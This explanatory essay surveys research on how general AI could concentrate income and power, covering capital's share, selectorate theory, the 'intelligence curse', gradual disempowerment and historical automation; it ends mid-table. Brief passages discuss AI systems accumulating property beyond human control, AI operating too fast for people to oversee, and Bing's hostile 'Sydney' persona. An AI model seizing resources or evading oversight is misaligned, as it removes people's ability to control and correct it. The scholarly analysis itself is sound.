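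Small differences in saving and returns compound. Suppose two families each start with $1m and earn 10% a year. One reinvests 80% of its return and the other reinvests 50%. After 50 years, the first has about $47m and the second about $11m. If the first family earned 12% instead, it would have about $98m.

Two things limit inequality in today's economy: faster saving by the rich lowers returns on capital and raises wages, and new entrepreneurs overtake old fortunes. Under full automation, saving would no longer have these effects, and new entrepreneurs would no longer overtake old fortunes if AI systems that people already owned did the entrepreneurs' work. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the heirs of people who were rich at the transition, saved most of their income and took the right risks. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up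 with rich ones, and they see a global tax on capital as almost the only remedy.

### Whether investors would keep building

Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on capital accumulating indefinitely, but Albrecht doubts that capital would keep earning enough to attract savings. Fast progress raises the return investors need, because it makes last year's chips obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, a machine has to earn 33% a year, no matter how many machines already exist. If returns fell below that, capital's share might settle at 70% or 80% instead of approaching 100%.

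The same objection applies to Restrepo's second assumption, since somebody has to pay for all that compute. It is less damaging to Korinek and Suh's baseline, which gets growth of 18% by assuming that machines earn 50% a year once labour is no longer scarce, with depreciation of 10%. Raising depreciation to 30% in their formula still leaves growth of 8%. Nobody knows whether machines would earn anything like 50%, so the objection does more to show that the forecast depends on these assumptions than to refute it.

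Competition could also erode the profits of today's AI companies. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first and ordinary ones later. Trammell and Patel note that the gains from railways went mostly to people who bought and sold goods, not to the railways' owners.

But owners' total share of income can rise even as the return on each machine falls. In the first table, at an elasticity of 2, the return on a unit of capital falls by 30% while capital's share rises from 40% to 57%. Competition would also make goods cheaper, but that would do little for people who have no wages or savings.

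### Whether people would keep what they own

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he objects to others they leave unstated. These include that people remain the main owners of capital, that they stay in control of AI systems far more capable than they are, and that someone keeps enforcing property rights over fortunes of any size. He argues that if AI systems could own property, those tasked with earning the highest returns would end up with most of it. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law at that point to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

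Property rules could also change while people stayed in charge. Voters who had lost their wages would have a reason to tax the owners, as Trammell and Patel recommend. Piketty (2025) now argues, in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, that politics and institutions explain most inequality, rather than economics and technology. The forecast that owners will receive nearly everything is therefore best read as a description of how markets would divide income if today's property rules lasted and nobody redistributed it. Owners would need courts and police to enforce those rules, and voters could change the rules only if the government still answered to them.

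## The case that rulers and firms will need people less

Several writers on AI expect governments to have less and less reason to answer to people whose work they no longer need. Much of their thinking resembles selectorate theory, which four political scientists developed to explain why some rulers look after the public and others a clique.

### Supporters and how rulers pay them

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) assumes that all leaders want to stay in office. It defines the selectorate as everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine how many supporters a leader needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate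 might be senior party members and the winning coalition a few dozen generals and officials. The theory became better known through the books *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) and *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) and the YouTube video *The Rules for Rulers*.

A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes or monopolies, which nobody else gets. She can also provide public goods, such as courts, which benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has $1bn, and spending it all on clinics and roads would be worth $2,000 to each resident.

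| Supporters the ruler needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of clinics and roads to each supporter | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10m | $2,000 | Cash |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 | Cash |
| 500,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | No preference |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $2,000 | Clinics and roads |

A ruler who needs a million supporters has reason to build clinics, even if she is no kinder than a ruler who needs a hundred. If she handed out cash instead, a rival could win her supporters over by promising clinics. A ruler with 100 supporters would lose them by building clinics, because a rival could offer each of them $10m. Most real policies mix public and private rewards. A defence contract, for example, protects everyone but can also enrich a crony.

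A challenger can promise the ruler's supporters a place in his coalition, but they can't be sure he will keep his word once he takes power. In the model, a supporter's chance of a lasting place is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. Suppose the coalition has 100 members, and each expects $10m over the next ten years. If the selectorate has 200 members, a supporter who changes sides has a one-in-two chance of keeping that income, so on average she loses $5m. If it has 100,000 members, her chance is one in a thousand, and on average she loses almost all of the $10m. The challenger then has to offer her much more, which lets the ruler spend less on her and keep the difference.

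### Where a ruler's money comes from

In the 2002 model, the ruler has a certain amount of money each year. Most real governments have to raise it from people's work, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated.

Suppose a ruler who needs only 100 supporters to stay in power collects $1bn a year in tax from workers. Spending $200m a year on schools and roads would raise workers' output, and the tax they pay, by half. She would collect an extra $500m and be $300m better off. Now suppose workers pay only $100m, and oil wells or data centres supply the other $900m. The same spending would bring in an extra $50m and leave her $150m worse off. She profits from it only if workers already pay more than $400m in tax.

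A ruler who needed a million supporters would still spend the money if the schools and roads were worth more than $200 to each of them. Income from AI could therefore remove a government's financial reason to look after people without removing its electoral reason. Norway, for example, has a large oil income and a government that answers to voters. A democracy would start behaving like an oil dictatorship only if its winning coalition also shrank. Many people worry that machine soldiers and officials would shrink it.

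### How well the theory fits the evidence

The theorists tested their ideas on data from many countries, using coalition size to predict outcomes such as public spending, life expectancy and civil liberties. But countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so the tests had to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy's other features. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the tests failed to do this because the theorists had controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict. The estimated effect of coalition size therefore included the effects of everything it had in common with democracy, exactly as if the tests had left democracy out.

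When Clarke and Stone put democracy back in, 33 of the 70 results lost statistical significance or changed direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, the theorists had estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, which was more than four times the corrected estimate. Clarke and Stone accept that the theory may still be right and the data inadequate, since the measure of coalition size had only five possible values.

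In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more than the other features of democracy did. The early estimates therefore look more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size. The other features still matter for the debate about AI, because if independent courts, newspapers and parties account for much of what democracies do for their citizens, they might protect people for some time after rulers stopped needing them.

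Counting supporters also leaves out whether they can act together. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found that most kinds of autocracy convince opponents of their resolve in military disputes as well as democracies do. The exceptions included dictatorships built around one person, where the leader can stop the elite from organising against him. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether selectorate theory's two main groups mean much in autocracies that have no working rules for replacing a leader. Rulers with small coalitions also behave very differently from one another. South Korea's military rulers presided over rapid growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while North Korea's leaders later presided over a famine. The theory explains what tempts rulers better than it predicts what a particular ruler will do.

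### How companies could empty out

Companies have a selectorate too. Harvard Growth Lab's talk on the theory, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, gives the example of shareholders, who have a legal say in choosing a company's leaders. Employees usually have no such vote, so their treatment depends more on how much the company needs their work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) point to Silicon Valley, where companies competing for scarce engineers have offered very high salaries, free meals and a laundry service.

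They expect AI to replace the staff of large office-based companies from the bottom up, a process they call "pyramid replacement". In their example, an AI system goes on sale in 2030 that is 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee. It does one employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most companies hire fewer graduates rather than fire anyone, and the bottom layer shrinks as existing staff leave or are promoted. Better systems then arrive, and managers use a recession or a bad quarter to lay off the remaining juniors. AI goes on to replace each layer of management until only the top executives are left, and some boards may eventually replace them too. Companies that refuse to automate lose business to rivals with lower costs.

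Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions, sceptical managers and work that relies on prestige or personal contact could slow this down. Their account also contains another obstacle, because companies hire juniors partly so that some will become seniors. If AI stopped improving halfway up the pyramid, companies that had stopped hiring juniors would run short of experienced managers, who could then demand high pay. Even if AI replaced everyone at large companies, people might find other work that machines could not do. The argument therefore depends on general AI, not just very good office software.

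### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and because people can threaten their hold on power. They expect AI to weaken both reasons, starting with money.

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil because it takes a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and countries are likely to control it, and it could bring in money without a productive population. Governments would tax AI companies instead of wages. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine say a country would be showing signs of the "intelligence curse" if its revenue came to look more like Saudi Arabia's than the OECD average. Such a country would have less reason to pay for schools or a safety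 net, because healthier and better-educated citizens would bring in little extra tax.

Drago and Laine argue that somebody still has to pay for the school, in answer to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers. If parents have no wages and the government gains nothing by educating their children, wanting a human teacher won't create a job for one. This also weakens the argument that customers' preference for human workers will support wages, since most customers need an income before they can act on that preference. Only people who own enough capital would be sure they could pay.

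Companies might not need ordinary customers either. They could sell land, energy and computing to one another and to governments, while rich owners spent their money on projects such as settling Mars.

Drago and Laine accept that people can sometimes force rulers to share wealth. They note that Norway's strong democracy spread its oil wealth widely, and that the threat of revolt pushed several Gulf monarchies into building welfare states. But they doubt that such threats would work against a dictator with general AI, who could detect plots more easily and take benefits away once the danger had passed. Oil states also have a long-term reason to develop other industries, because their oil will run out, and a state that relied on AI would lack that reason.

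Governments already spend a lot on people who bring in little money, which the financial part of the argument does not account for. Pensioners pay much less tax than they did while working, yet rich democracies support them because pensioners vote, younger people expect to grow old, and families would object to seeing their grandparents go hungry. So a democracy won't necessarily abandon people just because they bring in no money. But pensioners live among workers whose taxes and cooperation the state still needs, and no country has ever had a population made up almost entirely of people it did not need.

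### Mutual dependence between classes

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) focuses on the relationship between classes rather than on government revenue. He presents his argument as a tail risk, an outcome that may be unlikely but would be disastrous. In his account, European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. They also had an interest in public education and health care because they needed capable workers. If AI and humanoid robots did the work, strikes would no longer stop production, and elites would gain nothing from a healthy and educated population. He thinks this would be true however competitive the AI industry was.

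Even feudal lords depended on people. They specialised in violence and could not grow their own food, so they needed peasants. They also needed stewards, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths. A lord owed his peasants protection in return for their labour. Carvalho argues that the owners of AI and robots might need nobody outside their own circle, and so might owe nobody anything.

He doubts that sympathy would make up for this, because rich families could withdraw from society. He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and spends the profits on food, clothes and servants, paying several kinds of tax in the process. With better technology, it could use the factory to make robots that worked in the house and grew food and cotton on the family's land. The family would then buy and sell almost nothing, so it would pay little in the usual taxes and have few dealings with other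 people.

No family could be quite that self-sufficient. Its robots would need chips, minerals and spare parts, and a government could tax its land or robots. But rich families could trade with one another, as Carvalho suggests, and still need nothing from everyone else.

His claim that elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income is harder to accept, because it treats the elite as a single group. A faction losing a struggle for power might offer the public money in return for support. In selectorate terms, it would be trying to build a larger winning coalition. But the offer would make sense only if the public could still do something useful for that faction, such as voting or refusing to obey its rivals.

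Carvalho also expects AI to make unrest less common. He cites research showing that local governments in China have responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduced unrest. He adds that people might spend so much time in personalised virtual worlds that they lose interest in politics.

People could also become less useful by giving up on learning skills. Between two versions of one AI system, the share of entrants it could beat in coding competitions rose from about half to 85%. Carvalho argues that a student who reads about this has less reason to learn programming. Companies then find fewer good programmers and buy more AI, which discourages the next group of students. He also gives a counterexample from the board game Go. After a program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, human players studied how such programs played and changed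 their own game. In 2023, one of these players beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses. But most office workers, unlike Go players, can't win prizes and admiration for doing something that machines do better.

### Gradual disempowerment

Carvalho, like Drago and Laine, mostly expects a small group to gain the power that others lose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people in general could lose control, even if nobody seized power and no AI system rebelled. They look at the economy, culture and the state, and call each "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want.

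People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that none of the systems can work without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Cafés sell the coffee customers want because customers have money to spend, which they have mainly because someone needs their work.

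If AI did the work, people would have less to spend and less influence over what companies produced. AI systems would also make more of the decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, because companies that kept close human control would fall behind. More and more production might then go to AI-run companies and their data centres. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to describe people staying well off but controlling a shrinking part of the economy, and "absolute disempowerment" to describe people struggling to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run companies have bid up the price of land and energy.

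Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it would eventually run out of followers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such an ideology going by writing and spreading its ideas themselves. They see an early, mostly harmless example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later AI models, and some of those models could easily adopt the same personality. But people did much of the work of spreading it, so this is weak evidence that culture could continue without them.

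Governments would depend less on citizens' taxes, and they would rely more on AI systems to draft and interpret laws. Elections might continue while the laws became too complicated for voters, or even politicians, to understand.

Nobody would have to plan this. Companies automate to keep up with competitors, governments automate to keep up with other countries, and lonely people turn to AI companions they find patient and affectionate. Each choice may make sense to whoever makes it, even if together they leave people with less influence. Fixing one system can also weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would regain some influence over what companies make, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

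This argument explains well how most people could lose power without a coup, but it does less to show that everyone would. If a few directors and ministers can still change an AI system's instructions or turn it off, the result is rule by a small elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. That is a separate claim about controlling AI, and it doesn't follow from machines being able to do people's jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A long delay would give people time to change laws and institutions while they still had the power to do so.

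### Income, leverage and treatment

People could lose their income without losing their leverage, and could lose their leverage without rulers treating them worse, because each of these outcomes depends on different conditions.

| Claim | What it requires | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their income | Machines do nearly all paid work for less than people can live on, and most people own little capital | Some human work stays scarce, more people own capital, or governments pay them an income |
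| People lose their leverage | Employers and governments can carry on without most people's work, taxes, obedience or votes | Rulers still need human soldiers and officials, or can still lose elections |
| Rulers treat people worse | Rulers gain by neglecting people, and no law, rival or belief stops them | Supporting people costs little, or rulers want to do it |

People could lose their income without losing their leverage, or the reverse. In a country that still had a human army and honest elections, people without an income could vote themselves one. But someone living comfortably on dividends might have no way to stop a government from confiscating her shares.

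The comparison between AI and oil mainly concerns whether rulers would gain by neglecting people. To show that a democratic government could do this and stay in office, Drago and Laine would also have to explain how voters lost the power to remove it. The arguments by Carvalho and by Kulveit and colleagues about surveillance and complicated laws are attempts to explain this, but they are more speculative than the argument about money.

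Rulers might also treat people well without needing to. If the economy grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, paying everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of total output. A ruler might pay that much out of conviction or habit, or to avoid trouble. Selectorate theory suggests she would still be tempted to pay less, because she could keep whatever she didn't spend. The temptation would be stronger if people and data centres competed for the same land and energy, because supporting people would then cost more.

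## The case that political choices will decide who gains

Some writers accept that rulers and owners may be tempted to neglect people, but think that laws, bargaining and organised pressure can stop them. The best-known statement of this view is *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They argue that societies choose which machines to build as well as who gets the money from them.

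### Why higher productivity may not reach wages

In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the common belief that anything that raises productivity will eventually raise wages. They say this belief confuses average productivity with marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, which is what matters to an employer deciding whether to hire.

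Suppose ten people in a warehouse pack 1,000 boxes a day, and an eleventh could pack another 100. The owner then buys robots that do nearly all the packing and keeps two people to watch them. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 500, but a third person would have almost nothing to do, so the owner has no reason to hire one.

Workers fare worst under what Acemoglu and Johnson call "so-so automation", which displaces people while saving little. Their example is the supermarket self-checkout, which moves scanning from cashiers to customers but hardly makes groceries cheaper, so shoppers have little extra to spend on things that would create jobs elsewhere. The house-inspection firm described earlier replaced $40 of wages per report with $10 of software. If the software had cost $38, the same 40 people would have lost their jobs, but the price of a report could have fallen only from $150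 to $148. Sales might then have grown by about 3%, enough to bring back two people instead of 30.

Firms sometimes profit from machines that make the economy poorer. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) explain that some workers' wages include rents, which are pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a technician earns $50,000 a year and could produce and earn $35,000 elsewhere. If a machine does her job for $45,000, her employer saves $5,000 and she loses $15,000, a combined loss of $10,000. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite evidence that firms aim automation at jobs with high rents. They add that the US taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software to replace them.

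### Bargaining power

*Power and Progress* argues that workers get a share of the gains when they are strong enough to demand one. Loungani (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper*, summarises the book's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which new machines did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years. Workers then organised, and Loungani reports that British wages rose by more than 120% between 1840 and 1900, while productivity rose by 90%. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, finds other evidence in the book compelling. Countries where labour had more power made different choices about automation, and their companies still seem to compete well abroad.

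Jacobo (2023), in *There Is Power in General Equilibrium*, tries to separate the effects of bargaining power from those of technology in the United States since the Second World War. He concludes that the rise and later fall of workers' power was probably the main cause of changes in labour's share of income, with automation also a key factor. He inferred workers' power by calculating how much of it his model needed to fit the economic data, then checked whether this estimate moved with union membership, minimum wages and top tax rates. It did, but other changes in those decades could explain part of the pattern.

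### Steering invention

The book's boldest claim is that governments can push inventors towards tools that help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the options with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The "Automator" provides instructions that anyone who can use a screwdriver can follow, which destroys the value of a mechanic's training. The "Assistant" helps trained mechanics with difficult faults, but also lets novices compete with veterans. "Liftoff" teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet. They consider only Liftoff clearly good for workers, because it creates new tasks without making anybody's skills less scarce.

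They think governments could encourage such tools by buying them. Public money pays for 43% of health care and 92% of schooling in America, so officials could ask for AI that helps nurses and teachers do more.

Gans doubts that anyone can tell in advance which tools will help workers. A teaching aid might make good teachers more valuable, or it might let many more people teach. He points out that schools also make skills less scarce, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues come close to conceding the problem when they compare an AI helper for cleaners with the app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and that the employers want different things from it. If so, rules about how employers use AI may matter more than attempts to steer its development.

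In *Book review*, Noah Smith, who made the case from comparative advantage, criticises the book's history. The book attributes stagnant pay in early industrial Britain to textile machines, yet wages soared in China while garment workers there used descendants of the same machines. It credits the telegraph with creating work but faults modern communications for sending jobs abroad. The comparison between China and Britain is imperfect because China was catching up with richer countries. But Smith is right that the book often seems to judge a technology by what happened to wages afterwards, which would make it a poor guide to what governments should fund now.

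### What survives if AI becomes general

In 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson expected AI to add less to world output over five years than enthusiasts claimed. That forecast could still come true, but it rests on a dated view of AI, which has become capable much faster than they allowed for. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues still thought general AI was distant. They argued that AI would usually do better as an assistant than as a replacement, because only a tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

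Steering invention toward new tasks for workers would mainly help before general AI arrives, because general AI could do those tasks too. Until then, the policy could keep more people in work and unions stronger. With general AI, it would matter less to workers whether automation was "so-so" (replacing them with little gain in productivity) or more productive, because even large savings might create no jobs for them.

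The claim that markets do not automatically share gains holds up much better. Even if nobody had a job, taxes, competition law and the ownership of machines would still affect who got the money. But workers could no longer threaten to strike, which is one of the main ways they have influenced those rules.

### The balance between state and society

In earlier work, Acemoglu and James Robinson describe free societies as living in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order or protect rights and a state too strong for its citizens to restrain. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that general AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

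Governments would gain power because AI makes it easy to watch people. Police usually look through camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but AI could monitor every feed all the time. Officials could then strictly enforce laws that people tolerate only because enforcement is loose. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Few drivers would accept having to stop fully at every sign. AI agents could also replace many officials, and Bullock and colleagues say it is unclear whether these agents would have the loyalties that people bring to public service.

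The state could also become too weak. People could use AI to hide money in complicated financial structures or invent false identities. Billions of AI agents could generate more activity than regulators can follow, and new organisations made up mostly of AI agents might outcompete older institutions.

Bullock and colleagues do not estimate which danger is greater, and a country could face both. Its government might be able to watch every citizen and still be unable to control its largest AI company. Keeping AI out of government would also be risky, because officials without it might be unable to enforce the law against companies that had it. Bullock and colleagues recommend that governments use AI under human oversight and with strong privacy protections.

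### Whether owners need customers

Owners as a group don't get richer by giving people money to buy what the machines make, although people often argue that the need for buyers will force owners to share their gains. Each seller does need customers, but a baker who gives a man $10 to buy a $10 loaf gets her money back and has one loaf fewer.

Some owners might still want to share. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models an economy where people buy goods in order of need, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each owner, or "oligarch", controls the cheapest way of making one good. Production used to require skilled staff, but AI replaces them. The middle class disappears, and everyone except the owners earns the same basic wage for unskilled work.

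Suppose the wage is $100 a week, and every good sells for $10 and costs its owner $5 to make. On that wage alone, people can buy only the ten most basic goods. The government can tax the owners' profits and give everyone a basic income.

| Tax on profits | Weekly basic income | Goods each person buys | Owner's profit per customer on a basic good | Owner's profit per customer on the twelfth good | All owners' profit per person |
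|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | $5.00 | $0 | $50 |
| One-third | $20 | 12 | $3.33 | $3.33 | $40 |
| Three-quarters | $60 | 16 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $20 |

An owner who sells bread does best with no tax, because people buy bread anyway. An owner who sells the twelfth good, perhaps restaurant meals, has no mass market unless people get at least $20, so he would choose a tax of one-third if he alone decided policy. If the government could not collect that much, he might prefer to restrict AI so that companies kept employing skilled people who could afford his meals.

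If owners compete by lobbying instead, the outcome in Saint-Paul's model is AI with no redistribution. Moving from no tax to a tax of one-third costs the sellers of the ten basic goods $16.67 per person and brings the other two sellers only $6.67, so the sellers of basic goods can pay politicians more. If they expected high taxes anyway, for example because of public pressure, they would pay to block AI. Owners of luxury businesses who valued staying in business for its own sake might also outbid the sellers of basic goods.

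In Saint-Paul's model, people still earn a wage. General AI could take that away too, and then even bread sellers would lose their mass market. But owners could trade with one another, as Drago and Laine expect. Saint-Paul excludes this possibility by assuming that owners are too few to matter as customers and that modern production of goods that only they buy is never profitable.

Neither assumption has to be true once AI has removed most of the cost of starting production. A mining company can sell metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a chip maker, which sells chips back to the mining company. All three can spend their profits on rockets or country estates. Supermarket owners would lose a lot from this change, so they might support a basic income, at least until they had moved their money elsewhere.

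### Who makes the bargain

Hall (2026) argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that lasting social contracts come from people who fight for them. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, under pressure from sit-down strikes and from popular movements with more radical plans. Britain built its welfare state after a war that had mobilised the population, when people refused to go back to pre-war conditions.

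For this reason Hall does not expect much from the AI companies' own proposals, such as shorter working weeks and public wealth funds. He compares them to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't started. The companies would design the bargain partly to protect their own position, and the people it is meant for have not yet decided what they want. He thinks that if many of them lost their jobs, they would demand much more, including bans on AI in whole industries.

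Hall predicts a real backlash in the United States if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. He admits that the number is arbitrary, but it draws on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Those estimates come from times when unemployment usually rose as the economy weakened, and jobs lost during a boom could have a different effect. The New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite too, whereas owners in an AI boom would have more money than ever to spend on resisting reform. But anger could spread well beyond the unemployed, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and to people like themselves.

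He wants companies to publish data showing where AI is replacing people. He also suggests that they commit now to sharing profits if unemployment passes a set level, though somebody would still need the power to enforce that commitment.

### Votes without wages

Strikers, soldiers and wartime workers won Hall's bargains, and employers and governments needed all of them. That dependence is the main difficulty for the view that politics will decide the outcome. *Economists Being Economists*, in Issues in Science and Technology, asks who "we" are when Acemoglu and Johnson say that we must choose better technology. If people could make such choices only because employers and governments needed them, general AI might take away both their jobs and their ability to choose. Bullock and colleagues cite research arguing that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Jacobo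 finds that American support for unions and minimum wages rose and fell with the fear of communism, which suggests that governments were partly making concessions to head off a threat.

The reply is that people keep their votes and legal rights when wages fall. A government that wants to take these away has to cancel an election, defy a court or send soldiers into the streets. The public can see this happening, and those who work in the courts and the army can refuse to take part, as long as people still do those jobs.

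Some protections weaken without anyone trying to weaken them. A payroll tax raises less money as wages shrink, and a union loses members as its industry automates. Unemployment insurance based on past earnings gives nothing to a graduate who never found a first job. Voters could replace the payroll tax with a tax on profits or compute, but they would have to do it while the government still depended on people to count ballots and collect taxes.

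## What earlier automation did to workers

Employers have automated large amounts of work before, and most people eventually found other work. Economists who expect wages to survive general AI rely heavily on that record. It is less reassuring in its details, because the workers who lost their jobs often did not get the new ones, and in Britain average pay lagged behind output for decades.

### Engels' pause

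In 1845, Friedrich Engels wrote that the Industrial Revolution had made mill owners rich but left English workers no better off. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) finds that he was roughly right. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Real wages did not grow at all in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, while the famous inventions were spreading. Over the sixty years after 1840, wages grew faster than output per worker.

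| Period | Growth in output per worker, a year | Growth in real wages, a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and its end by the supply of capital. The new technology needed a lot of capital, so the gross return on it rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of these profits. Once they had built up as much capital as the technology required, wages began to rise in line with output. An economy behaves this way when machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other.

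Allen's model fits the figures without including unions or strikes, which Acemoglu and Johnson think were essential. That doesn't prove them wrong, since workers were organising in the same decades. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen suspects these mattered less, because his model reproduces the pause without them.

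Some economic historians doubt that owners gained at workers' expense. Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster than Allen's sources suggest and output more slowly, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of income hardly changed. Both can be true if the things workers buy become more expensive relative to the things they make. Suppose a spinner produces 20% more yarn and her pay, measured in yarn, also rises by 20%. If food and rent rise by 20% relative to yarn, she lives no better, but her employer's share of the mill's revenue is no larger than before. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a case of technology badly damaging labour's share.

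Allen also considered price changes. Even without adjusting for inflation, he found that labour's share of income fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The evidence that living standards stagnated is therefore stronger than the evidence that income moved from workers to owners.

National averages hide how badly some trades did. Power looms replaced handloom weavers, whose wages collapsed, and the recovery after 1840 did not bring their trade back. If a trade employs one worker in twenty at average pay and that pay halves, the national average falls by only 2.5%, and a small rise elsewhere can offset that. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that wage inequality grew between 1770 and 1840 while average wages stayed flat, so some workers must have lost ground. He finds the same pattern after 1970.

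### Telephone operators

In 1920, American telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all were young, white, American-born women, and they worked for AT&T, the country's largest employer. Over the next twenty years, mechanical switches replaced most local operators in more than half of the network. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied 2,846 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, where the change usually happened all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had adopted mechanical switching.

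Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that switched to dial telephones with those that had not, before and after each change. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, which they accounted for, but some of the timing was haphazard. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't get them until 1939.

After a switch to automation, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50–80%. This removed about 2% of the group's jobs. Because turnover was high, as many as 10–15% of the women in the worst-affected age groups may have lost a chance at a first job.

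Even so, women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as similar women elsewhere. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's wages fell much, though wage records from the period are limited.

Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in her neighbourhood. Operators who had been over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later if their city had switched. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, those whose city had switched were in occupations that paid about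 5% less.

A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 women who had lost jobs as telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, including in shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

Feigenbaum and Gross also asked where the new jobs came from. Dial telephones did little to raise productivity, so cheaper calls could not explain the new jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They inferred that employers found new work for young women who had become easier to hire, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of new tasks predicts. But job losses seem to have outweighed the new work in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression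 had left demand weak.

### Industrial robots

The number of industrial robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect on American workers. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and from how fast those industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. Directly comparing places with many robots to places with few could mislead, because a local boom might lead firms to buy robots and hire people at the same time.

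| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Share of people with a job | Wages | Jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
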